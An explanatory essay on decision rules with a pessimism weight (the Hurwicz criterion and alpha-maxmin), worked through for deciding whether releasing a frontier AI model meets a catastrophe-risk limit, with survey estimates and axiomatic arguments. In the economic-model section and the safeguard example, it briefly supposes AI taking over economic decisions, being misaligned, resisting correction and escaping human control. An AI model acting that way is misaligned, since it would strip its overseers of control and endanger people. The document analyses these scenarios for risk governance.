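# Choosing the pessimism weight when judging whether AI catastrophe risk is acceptable

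## What does the pessimism weight do to a range of catastrophe estimates?

The pessimism weight, usually written alpha (α), is a number between 0 and 1 used in a family of rules for making decisions when there is no agreed probability for what might go wrong. These rules take a weighted average of an option's worst and best credible evaluations, and alpha is the weight on the worst. Economists have worked on these rules since 1951, for all kinds of choices. They apply to artificial intelligence because a company or regulator deciding whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may face widely different estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the decision can depend on how much weight the highest estimate gets.

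Recent surveys give an idea of the spread of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents estimates from a panel of AI experts, collected in May and June 2026, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, rising to 1% and 5% by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For dangerous AI capabilities alone, the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they take pragmatic precautions.

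Part of that gap comes from definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted more than one million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, as catastrophic. They point out that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold (800 million deaths, in one case) produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. These estimates can't be combined, because a credible range, from a lowest probability L to a highest probability U, has to concern a single event over a single period. A statistical interval around a survey average can't serve as that range either. Saeri and colleagues' interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5% average describes the precision of the panel's mean, and individual experts may disagree by much more than that.

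### Risk and ambiguity

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet on red from the first urn involves risk, because the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known to be 50%. A bet on red from the second involves ambiguity, because the probability itself is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made the urn example famous in 1961. People tend to prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

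The release of a new frontier model looks more like the second urn. There is no long record of comparable releases from which to estimate how often catastrophe occurs, and experts who share most of the same evidence still disagree. One could average their estimates and treat the result as a known probability. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 1.5%, the average is 0.24%. But that figure depends on how many people hold each view, and a decision-maker who sees only the average can't tell that the forecasters disagree. Rules with a pessimism weight instead use the lowest and highest estimates, regardless of how many forecasters give each one.

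### One weight, two rules

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, stated the original rule in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities at all. The Hurwicz criterion gives each option the score

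α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

and recommends the option with the highest score.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) works through a choice among company shares whose payoffs depend on the state of the economy, without using probabilities. One share pays between 23 and 37, another between 22 and 76, and a third between 1 and 96. When the pessimism weight, alpha, is 1, only the worst outcome counts, a special case called maximin, and the first share wins by 23 to 22. When alpha is 0, only the best outcome counts, and the third share wins with 96. When alpha is 0.5, the second share wins narrowly with a score of 49, against 48.5 for the third and 30 for the first.

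The Hurwicz criterion is a poor guide to catastrophe because it leaves out probabilities. Suppose a release brings a benefit worth 1 if all goes well and a loss of 99 if it ends in catastrophe. At alpha 0.5, the criterion scores the release at −49 whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a trillion, because catastrophe is the worst possible outcome in both cases. Better safety evidence could not improve the score unless it ruled catastrophe out entirely.

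The later rule, alpha-maxmin expected utility, repairs this by moving the weighting up a level. It starts from a set of probability distributions, all of which the evidence leaves open. For each distribution one works out the option's expected utility, meaning the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The score is then

α × (lowest expected utility in the set) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility in the set).

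The release above scores almost exactly 1 if the chance of catastrophe is known to be one in a trillion, and −9 if it is known to be one in ten. Alpha doesn't affect either score, because there is no range of estimates to weight when the probability is known.

Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, traces the idea to another note that Hurwicz published in 1951, in the journal *Econometrica*. Economists today usually credit the modern form to a 2004 paper by Ghirardato and colleagues, as *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) does. The 2026 paper also gives a practical reason to choose this model over its competitors, which is that the set of distributions goes straight into the formula. Other well-known models of ambiguity require the user to assign probabilities to the distributions in the set or attach penalties to them. Experts who can offer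 only a range for the chance of catastrophe do not provide this information.

At alpha 1 the rule becomes the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), as *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) notes, and at alpha 0 it becomes the corresponding maxmax rule. Pittarelli shows that the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one probability distribution, and to the Hurwicz criterion when the set contains every possible distribution.

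One of Pittarelli's examples shows where a set of distributions can come from. A container holds objects of which 70% are black and 30% white, and 60% are spheres and 40% cylinders. Nobody knows how colour and shape are related, so the chance that a randomly drawn object is a white sphere could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Guessing "white sphere" gains 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong, so its expected payoff is between −50 and 127. The most cautious guess, "black cylinder", has an expected payoff between 0.1 and 3.4. The rule favours the bold guess when alpha is below about 0.71 and the cautious one when it is above. Pittarelli then adds data on the objects' materials, which raise the minimum chance of a white sphere to 0.1. The bold guess now has an expected payoff of at least 9, and the rule favours it at every alpha.

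The urn example implies a neutral weight of 0.5. A bet that pays 1 on red from the undisclosed urn has an expected payoff of 0 at worst and 1 at best, so its score is 1 − α. The same bet on the fifty-fifty urn scores 0.5. Under this family of rules, someone with α above 0.5 is therefore ambiguity averse and prefers the urn with known contents.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) also finds a threshold at one half, for a different decision about AI. A designer must choose how far to rely on an AI that may or may not be aligned, and an aligned AI is assumed always to describe the case at hand truthfully. The running example is a hospital predicting which heart patients need a procedure. The designer does best to trust the AI when the weight on the worst case is low, and to ignore it altogether when the weight is above one half. Between those ranges, hedging can be best.

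### From the weight to a release decision

Applied to a release, the rule reduces to a comparison between two numbers. Suppose that releasing a model yields a benefit B if no catastrophe follows and a loss C if one does, and that withholding it yields 0. If the probability of catastrophe were a known number p, the expected value of release would be

(1 − p) × B − p × C = B − p × (B + C).

This value falls as p rises. Over a credible range from L to U, the worst evaluation of release therefore comes at p = U and the best at p = L. Giving them the weights α and 1 − α produces

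α × [B − U × (B + C)] + (1 − α) × [B − L × (B + C)] = B − q × (B + C),

where

q = α × U + (1 − α) × L.

The weighted probability q is the single figure to which the rule reduces the range. Withholding scores 0 at every probability, so the rule permits release when B − q × (B + C) is at least 0, or in other words when

q ≤ B / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the risk limit T, the highest probability of catastrophe that is acceptable for this decision. T implies a ratio between the harm of the catastrophe, C, and the benefit, B, because C / B = (1 − T) / T. A limit of 1% implies that the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and a limit of one in 10,000 implies that it is 9,999 times as bad. On this reading, a regulator who announces a limit without mentioning benefits still takes a position on that ratio.

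Take B = 1 and C = 99 again, so that T is 1%, and let the credible range run from 0.1% to 1.5%.

| Alpha | Weighted probability q | Value of release | Verdict | Value under the 1951 Hurwicz criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.9 | release | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.2 | release | −49 |
| 1 | 1.5% | −0.5 | withhold | −99 |

Under alpha-maxmin, the verdict changes at a pessimism weight (alpha) of about 0.64. The 1951 criterion rules out release at every alpha above 0.01, whatever the experts' range. Alpha-maxmin would give the same verdict if the range ran from 0 to 1, because q would then equal alpha.

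The value of q depends on the option under evaluation, so it is not the decision maker's own estimate of the danger. If a wager, taken by itself, pays out only when the catastrophe happens, its worst case is a low probability of catastrophe, so the weight alpha falls on L instead of U. With alpha at 1, the same person would assess the release as though catastrophe had a 1.5% chance and the wager as though it had a 0.1% chance, and no single estimate of the probability fits both assessments.

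The derivation simplifies by treating the benefit B, like C, as a single number that is the same in every credible case. The benefits of a frontier model are also uncertain, and its developer may value them differently from someone who bears the risk. If B had a range as well, the worst credible evaluation might combine a small benefit with a high risk, and comparing q with one fixed limit would no longer be enough. Holding B fixed does keep the effect of alpha separate from disagreements about what AI is good for. Developers say they weigh benefits against costs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, states the aim that the benefits of its models should exceed their costs from the standpoint of the world at large.

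### Which end the weight falls on

Alpha here is the weight on the worst case, as it is for Pittarelli and Denœux, who calls it the pessimism index. The blog post that recounts Hurwicz's 1951 papers first uses alpha as the weight on the best case. Its sequel, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), assigns alpha to the worst case in the text but multiplies it by the best case in the formula that immediately follows.

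Confusing the weight on the best case with the weight on the worst case can reverse a decision. In the release example, a recommended weight of 0.3 on the best case means an alpha of 0.7, which makes q 1.08% and rules out the release. A reader who mistakes the 0.3 for the weight on the worst case gets a q of 0.52%, which would allow the release. Weights from a source that applies them to the best case need to be subtracted from 1 before they are compared with weights on the worst case.

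### Total risk and added risk

Because the derivation gives withholding a value of 0, L and U have to bound the risk that the release adds. Suppose the probability of the catastrophe is p₀ without the release and p₀ + d with it. Withholding is then worth −p₀ × C, and the same algebra permits release when d is at most (1 − p₀) × T. When p₀ is small, this limit is close to T, so one can compare the added risk with T directly.

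Whether a figure is the total risk or the added risk matters much more. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if large language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. The total risk in the second case is 1.5%, but the difference between the two medians is 1.2 percentage points. If the limit were 1.3%, the verdict would depend on which figure went into the formula. Even the 1.2 points describe the effect of a level of capability across the world, and one company's release might account for only part of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts also cover AI-caused catastrophe from all systems together, so nobody can use their 5% by 2050 as the value of U for a single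 model.

Added risk also needs a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any use of language models, estimated from historical frequencies and case studies, and calls the increase over it marginal risk. It notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI have no such baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers choose different baselines. The paper warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. Suppose each new model has to stay within a 1% limit on added risk, measured against the models already on the market. Ten successive releases that each add half a percentage point would all pass, but together they would raise the total risk by five points.

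Anthropic applies extra scrutiny to arguments of this form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, when a decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

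## How far do verdicts on releasing a frontier model swing as the weight changes?

A release passes when the weighted probability q is no higher than the risk limit T. Since q equals L + α × (U − L), it starts at the bottom of the credible range when alpha is 0 and rises in a straight line to the top as alpha goes to 1. The verdict flips where that line crosses the limit. Setting L + α × (U − L) equal to T and solving for alpha gives the break-even weight:

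(T − L) / (U − L)

A decision-maker whose alpha is at or below this number releases the model, and one whose alpha is above it withholds the model.

### When the choice of alpha makes no difference

If T is below L, the break-even weight is negative, so even someone who looks only at the best credible case withholds the model. For example, a credible range of 2% to 30% fails a 1% limit at every alpha. If T is at or above U, the break-even weight is at least 1, so even maximin permits release. This happens under the same 1% limit when the credible range is 0.1% to 0.8%.

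People with different weights can also agree when the limit lies inside the range. Suppose one regulator uses an alpha of 0.4 and another uses 0.6. They disagree about release only if the limit falls between their two values of q. The gap between those values is the difference between the weights multiplied by the width of the range, which here is 0.2 × (U − L).

Sometimes the break-even weight is so close to 0 or 1 that nearly everyone agrees on the choice. Pittarelli gives an example, using payoffs instead of catastrophe probabilities, in which one action is better for every alpha below 944/944.1. Its rival does slightly better in the worst case but far worse in the best case, so only someone who gives the best case less than about 1/9,400 of the weight would choose the rival.

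### Three invented releases

Take some invented numbers. Evaluators agree that releasing a model would add between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the probability of a catastrophe, and the risk limit is 1 in 10,000. The break-even weight is

(0.0001 − 0.000001) / (0.001 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.10.

At an alpha of 0.5, the neutral weight in the urn example, q is about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. So a person with no aversion to ambiguity would withhold this model, even though the lowest credible estimate is a hundred times smaller than the limit. Someone would release it only if they put about nine-tenths of the weight on the best case.

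Two narrower ranges, also invented, give quite different results under the same limit. The table shows q in units of 1 in 10,000, so a release passes if its figure is 1 or less.

| Alpha | Range 0.01 to 10 | Range 0.5 to 2 | Range 0.2 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, release | 0.50, release | 0.20, release |
| 0.05 | 0.51, release | 0.58, release | 0.25, release |
| 0.25 | 2.51, withhold | 0.88, release | 0.45, release |
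| 0.5 | 5.01, withhold | 1.25, withhold | 0.70, release |
| 0.75 | 7.50, withhold | 1.63, withhold | 0.95, release |
| 1 | 10.00, withhold | 2.00, withhold | 1.20, withhold |
| Break-even weight | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The widest range produces by far the largest swing in q, a thousandfold increase between alpha 0 and alpha 1, but the verdict is the same for nine-tenths of the possible weights. The regulators with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would agree about all three models, withholding the first two and releasing the last.

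The lower ends of the two narrow ranges differ by a factor of 2.5 and the upper ends by less than a factor of 2, much less than experts on AI risk usually disagree. Yet the break-even weight goes from 0.33 to 0.80, so someone at the neutral weight gets opposite verdicts. In cases like these, a modest revision of the evidence can matter more than whether alpha is 0.5 or 0.6.

### Why the top of a wide range decides

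When U is hundreds or thousands of times larger than L, the term (1 − α) × L adds little to the weighted probability q unless α is very close to 0. So q is roughly α × U, and the break-even weight is roughly T / U.

In the widest invented example, cutting the lower estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion raises the break-even weight only from 0.099 to 0.100. Halving the upper estimate, to 1 in 2,000, doubles the break-even weight to about 0.20. Someone at alpha 0.5 would release the model only if the upper estimate fell to about 2 in 10,000, a fifth of its starting value. If the upper estimate stayed where it started, cutting the lower one even to zero would not change their verdict. A developer who wants to change a cautious regulator's mind therefore needs evidence against the worst credible scenario, because another optimistic estimate would help little.

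The upper estimate is also the hardest number to check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The logarithmic score and the Brier score are two standard ways of grading forecasts against what happened. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, so ordinary track records are far too short to reveal the second forecaster's error.

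If the cautious forecaster joins the panel for the hypothetical release, her 1% becomes the new U. The break-even weight then drops from 0.10 to about 0.01, and practically everyone would have to withhold the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect published estimates of extinction risk to be too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster is safer reporting the upper end of her range. Neither argument measures the size of any bias. The thought experiment shows that an inflated U would go unnoticed, but it leaves open whether any particular U is inflated, so a regulator who cut the top estimate on these grounds would also be guessing.

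### Published estimates

A 2024 study, cited in Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared two groups of forecasters with this kind of disagreement. The "skeptics" put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and the "concerned" group put it at 25%. With these estimates as L and U, the break-even weight is about 0.04 for a limit of 1%, 0.20 for a limit of 5% and 0.40 for a limit of 10%. At alpha 0.5, q is 12.6%, which exceeds all three limits.

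Other published estimates give different ranges. Narayanan and Kapoor report results from a late 2022 forecasting tournament on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among AI experts, the median was 3%, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 0.25% and 12%. Among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events, the median was 0.38% and the 75th percentile was 1%, while the 25th percentile was too close to zero to read off the graph. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists a much wider range of estimates from prominent individuals, from below 0.01% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will kill everyone.

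| Range | L | U | Break-even at a 1% limit | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics to concerned group | 0.1% | 25% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AI experts, middle half | 0.25% | 12% | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Superforecasters, middle half | about 0 | 1% | release at every alpha | release at every alpha | release at every alpha |
| Prominent individuals | 0.01% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

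The middle half of a panel leaves out the most worried quarter and the least worried quarter, so those two rows are narrower than the full range of opinion. Someone has to judge whether the excluded estimates are credible before applying alpha. With a limit of 10%, someone at alpha 0.5 would approve the release using the AI experts' middle half but reject it using the range between the skeptics and the concerned group.

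Like the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, these numbers estimate the total risk from all AI systems, not the risk that one release adds. Here the period is the rest of the century. Lohn describes the event behind the 0.001 and 0.25 as existential catastrophe in one place and as extinction by 2100 in another, but an existential catastrophe can also mean that people survive and permanently lose control of their future. If a single release accounted for a hundredth of the risk, its range would run from 0.001% to 0.25%, and a 1% limit would permit it at every alpha. The true share can't be inferred from the survey answers.

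### What an expert's single number leaves out

Using 0.25 as the top of a range raises a further difficulty. Lohn argues that a single probability hides how much the expert doesn't know. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star, so you can be 1/6 confident that a star will come up, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

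Denœux gives a version of the pessimism-weighted rule for evidence in this form. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, the rule uses Belief as L and Plausibility as U. In the die example, q ranges from 1/6 to 4/6, and the answer of 1/3 comes from a weight of 1/3 on the higher figure.

An estimate of 25% for catastrophe could likewise come from an expert who is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, with no ignorance. Belief and Plausibility are then both 25%, and a 10% limit rules out the release at every alpha. The same estimate could also come from someone with 0.1% certainty that catastrophe will happen, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Belief is then 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so the same limit gives a break-even alpha of 0.10. Even the skeptics' 0.1% is compatible with a Plausibility of 50%, in which case anyone with an alpha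 above 0.20 should withhold the model. Lohn made up these breakdowns to show what is mathematically possible. Nobody had asked the two groups how much they thought they didn't know, and he suggests that policymakers start asking experts this.

The method for combining experts' judgments also matters. In another of Lohn's illustrations, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. Suppose the limit is 10%.

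- If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, and the experts have independent evidence, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility 100%. The release fails at every alpha.
- If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard method (Dempster's rule) sets aside the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left. Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%, and the release passes at every alpha.
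- A different method (Yager's rule) counts the conflict as ignorance. The range is then 3% to 32%, and the break-even weight is about 0.24.

So the same two starting numbers can lead to a verdict for release, a verdict against it, or a dispute about alpha. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming of the approach. He also warns that after an analyst combines conflicting evidence, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be true lower and upper bounds on a probability.

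### Averaging orders of magnitude instead

The ordinary average of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 may seem unfair to the lower estimate, since the result is so close to half the higher one. One could average the logarithms of the two numbers instead, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. The weighted probability becomes

q = U^α × L^(1 − α)

and the break-even weight becomes log(T / L) / log(U / L).

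This reverses the verdict at alpha 0.5 for the widest invented range. The weighted probability falls from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 32,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000. The break-even weight rises from 0.10 to 0.67. The effect is smaller for narrow ranges, as the table shows.

| Range | Limit | Break-even, ordinary average | Break-even, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
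| 0.5 to 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% to 25% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% to 25% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% to 25% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The case for the ordinary average is that expected losses are proportional to probabilities, not to their logarithms. Suppose a fair coin toss determined whether the model's added risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but nobody has seen the result. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 2,000, which is what the ordinary average gives at alpha 0.5. The logarithmic average is about sixteen times too low, so using it would lead a regulator to accept releases that cause more expected harm than the limit was meant to allow.

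Logarithms make more sense if the experts are all trying to measure one quantity and their errors multiply, so that an estimate ten times too high and another ten times too low should cancel out. This is a reason to merge the estimates into one figure before making the decision. Lohn recommends a related technique, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have judged the same evidence differently. But pooling gives each expert a weight, whereas alpha is the weight on the worst case, whichever expert it comes from. Someone who acts on a single pooled probability has no range of estimates left to apply alpha to.

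Averaging logarithms also makes the verdict depend heavily on the lowest estimate. If the most optimistic expert revises their estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, q at alpha 0.5 falls from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in a million. If the lowest estimate is zero, q is zero for every alpha below 1, however high the highest estimate is. This is a practical problem because the 25th percentile of the tournament's superforecasters was barely distinguishable from zero. With logarithmic averaging, a developer could get a model released by finding one extremely optimistic expert, who would barely change the ordinary average.

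A multiplicative rule has some support in the literature, although for a different quantity. *How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) mentions that Ken Binmore's 2009 book *Rational Decisions* defends a multiplicative version of the Hurwicz criterion. The paper is about bets, so the probabilities in question are chances of winning. For a release, the equivalent is the chance that no catastrophe follows. Applying the multiplicative rule to that chance in the widest invented example, with alpha at 0.5, implies a 5.006 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, compared with 5.005 in 10,000 from the ordinary average. The release would still be unacceptable under this version of the rule, because multiplying probabilities close to 1 has nearly the same effect as adding up the small amounts by which they fall short of 1.

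In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) later derived the ordinary weighted average from a set of postulates. One of them requires the formula to be smooth even where the lower and upper probabilities are both zero. Binmore concedes in a footnote that the multiplicative form would remain possible if smoothness were not required at that point.

### Limits from an economic model

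The examples so far have used round numbers for the risk limit. Growiec and Prettner try to calculate the limit by asking how high a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI never takes over the main decisions in the economy. If it does, there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows far faster for ever. The planner adds up wellbeing over all future years, giving less weight to later ones, and counts extinction as zero.

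Let W₀ be the total without a takeover and W₁ the total with a successful one. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ equals W₀, so the highest acceptable probability is 1 − W₀ / W₁. This matches the earlier limit, B / (B + C), if the benefit B is the improvement W₁ − W₀ and the loss C is W₀, everything people would have had without the AI.

The answer depends most on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. Wellbeing has a ceiling only when this coefficient is above 1, in which case people who are already well off have little to gain from explosive growth. The next table assumes growth of 30% a year after a successful takeover and a discount rate of 3%. Its last column applies each limit to the range of 0.1% to 25% from the skeptics and the concerned group.

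| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Verdict on a range of 0.1% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | go ahead at every alpha |
| 1 | 45% | go ahead at every alpha |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | go ahead only if alpha is below about 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.001%, or about 1 in 87,000 | refrain at every alpha |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, based on studies of individual behavior, which gives a limit of 0.28%. With that coefficient, varying growth from 5% to 40% and the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% changes the limit only moderately, between about 0.05% and 0.30%. With a coefficient of 1, the same variations move it between 5.5% and 91%. Two planners who agree on the estimates and on alpha could still reach opposite verdicts if one uses a coefficient of 1 and the other uses 2.

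The verdict also depends on when extinction would come. With the preferred settings, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that the AI later resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years. If the danger instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never goes ahead.

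These limits concern the decision to build AI that can do all economically valuable work, a much bigger step than releasing the next frontier model. They also apply to the risk once a takeover has happened, whereas the 0.1% and 25% estimates include the possibility that no such AI arrives. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, four events each have a 50% chance: such AI arrives, it takes over, it is misaligned from the start, and, if it isn't, it later goes wrong and resists correction. The overall chance of doom is 19%, but the chance given a takeover is 75%. Estimates of the risk after a takeover would therefore be higher, and the verdicts in the table would be stricter.

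Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their economic assumptions, because studies of how individuals spread their spending over time may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction. The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich people are today compared with bare subsistence, which the model uses as its unit of consumption. The published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which puts wellbeing within half a percent of its ceiling and leaves little for growth to add. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give a limit of about 6.2%, and the break-even weight for the range of 0.1% to 25% would rise from 0.007 to about 0.24.

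## What do the axioms behind the rule settle about the weight?

In decision theory, an axiom is a condition that its proponents think any reasonable person's choices should meet. If a plausible set of axioms implied a single pessimism weight, a regulator could adopt it and justify it to anyone who preferred another. Economists and philosophers have been proposing axioms for these rules since 1951. The axioms largely determine the form of the rule, a weighted average of the worst and best cases, but most are compatible with any pessimism weight, alpha, from 0 to 1. Of the few that imply a specific value, nearly all imply 0 or 1.

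### Why only the two ends of the range count

Hurwicz cared less about his weighted average than about a wider class of rules, those that judge an option by its worst and best cases alone. At the end of 1951 he published conditions that commit anyone who accepts them to this class, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up the result. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, with four conditions:

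- Ordering: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Every option is also at least as good as itself.
- Weak dominance: an option that does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world is at least as good, and an option that does better in every state is better.
- Relabelling: it makes no difference which state has which outcome.
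- Merging: if neither of two options distinguishes between two states, treating those states as one doesn't change how the options compare.

Hurwicz had ordinary outcomes in mind, but the argument also works if the states are rival hypotheses about how dangerous a model is, and the decision-maker has no probabilities for the hypotheses. Take three hypotheses that put the chance of catastrophe from a release at 0.1%, 5% and 25%, written (0.1, 5, 25) for short. The four conditions imply that the 5% is irrelevant:

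1. Begin with only two hypotheses and two possible releases, (0.1, 25) and (25, 0.1). They differ only in which hypothesis goes with which risk, so by relabelling they are equally good.
2. Split the first hypothesis into two versions that differ in some detail with no bearing on the risk. The releases become (0.1, 0.1, 25) and (25, 25, 0.1). By merging, they are still equally good.
3. Relabelling turns (25, 25, 0.1) into (0.1, 25, 25). So (0.1, 0.1, 25) is exactly as good as (0.1, 25, 25).
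4. Under every hypothesis, (0.1, 5, 25) is at least as risky as (0.1, 0.1, 25) and no riskier than (0.1, 25, 25). By weak dominance its value lies between theirs, and since those two are equally good, all three are.

The same steps work for any middle number between the two ends, such as 1 or 20. So two releases with the same lowest and highest risks must be equally good. A release whose lowest and highest risks are both smaller than another's must be better, because we can replace each release's middle number with its lowest number and then apply weak dominance.

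Because merging treats forecasters who agree as a single hypothesis, these rules also ignore how many forecasters hold each view. An ordinary average violates this condition, as Denœux shows with the investment example. When the investor averages over three economic scenarios, the best share is the one that pays between 22 and 76. If the investor splits the first scenario into a version with life on Mars and a version without, the share with the best average is instead one that pays between 2 and 70. Learning that Mars is lifeless would then switch the choice back to the original share.

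Arrow and Hurwicz also required that adding a new option not change the ranking of the old ones. This excludes minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. In the same example, minimax regret first picks the share paying between 2 and 70, but when another share comes on the market, it picks the existing share paying between 22 and 76 instead. Denœux considers the theorem a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion.

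The argument supports the whole class of rules, though, since every alpha from 0 to 1 satisfies the four conditions. Pettigrew points out that some rules with no constant weight also satisfy them, such as one whose weights depend on the gap between the best and worst cases.

The four conditions settle a release decision only when the risk limit lies outside the credible range, where alpha makes no difference. When the limit falls inside the range, a weight is needed because release is better than withholding at one end and worse at the other, and the conditions don't determine which to choose.

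### A safeguard that earns no credit

Suppose the three hypotheses concern different dangers. On the 5% hypothesis, the threat is misuse by amateurs, and a filter on the model's answers would stop most of it. On the 25% hypothesis, the threat is that people lose control of the model, and a filter would not help. On the 0.1% hypothesis, both dangers are small. The filter changes the risks from (0.1%, 5%, 25%) to (0.1%, 1%, 25%).

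The filter doesn't change the credible range, so it doesn't change the weighted probability q at any alpha. At alpha 0.5, for example, q is 12.55% with or without the filter. The filter cuts the risk by four-fifths if the middle hypothesis is true and does no harm if it isn't, but q doesn't reflect this benefit.

Most people would accept strict dominance, a stronger condition than weak dominance. Under strict dominance, an option is better overall if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The release with the filter meets this condition, so it should be better than the release without it. But the four conditions imply that the two releases are equally good, so replacing weak dominance with strict dominance makes the conditions contradict each other. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* notes that every rule in Hurwicz's class has this problem.

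One could use strict dominance as a tie-breaker, but this would help only if the filter didn't make the model less useful. Suppose it lowers the benefit of release slightly, from 1 to 0.99, while the loss from catastrophe stays at 99. The value of release then falls from 0.9 to 0.89 at the top of the range and from −24 to −24.01 at the bottom. Anyone following the rule would leave the filter out, whatever their alpha, even though it raises the value of release from −4 to about −0.01 under the middle hypothesis.

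Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns the conflict into a general impossibility theorem. His proof needs only payoffs of 1 and 2:

1. By symmetry, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good.
2. Splitting the second state gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which are still equally good.
3. A new option, (2, 2, 1), differs from (1, 2, 2) only by a swap of two states, so those are equally good as well.
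4. It follows that (2, 2, 1) is no better than (2, 1, 1), even though it is never worse and pays more in the second state.

The proof also assumes that adding an option doesn't affect how the others compare. No rule can satisfy all the conditions, and Gustafsson lists which ones the familiar rules violate.

| Rule | What it violates |
|---|---|
| Laplace: give every state the same probability | merging |
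| Maximin | strict dominance |
| Hurwicz criterion | strict dominance |
| Minimax regret | strict dominance, and independence from added options |
| Leximin: compare worst cases, then the next worst if those tie, and so on | merging |

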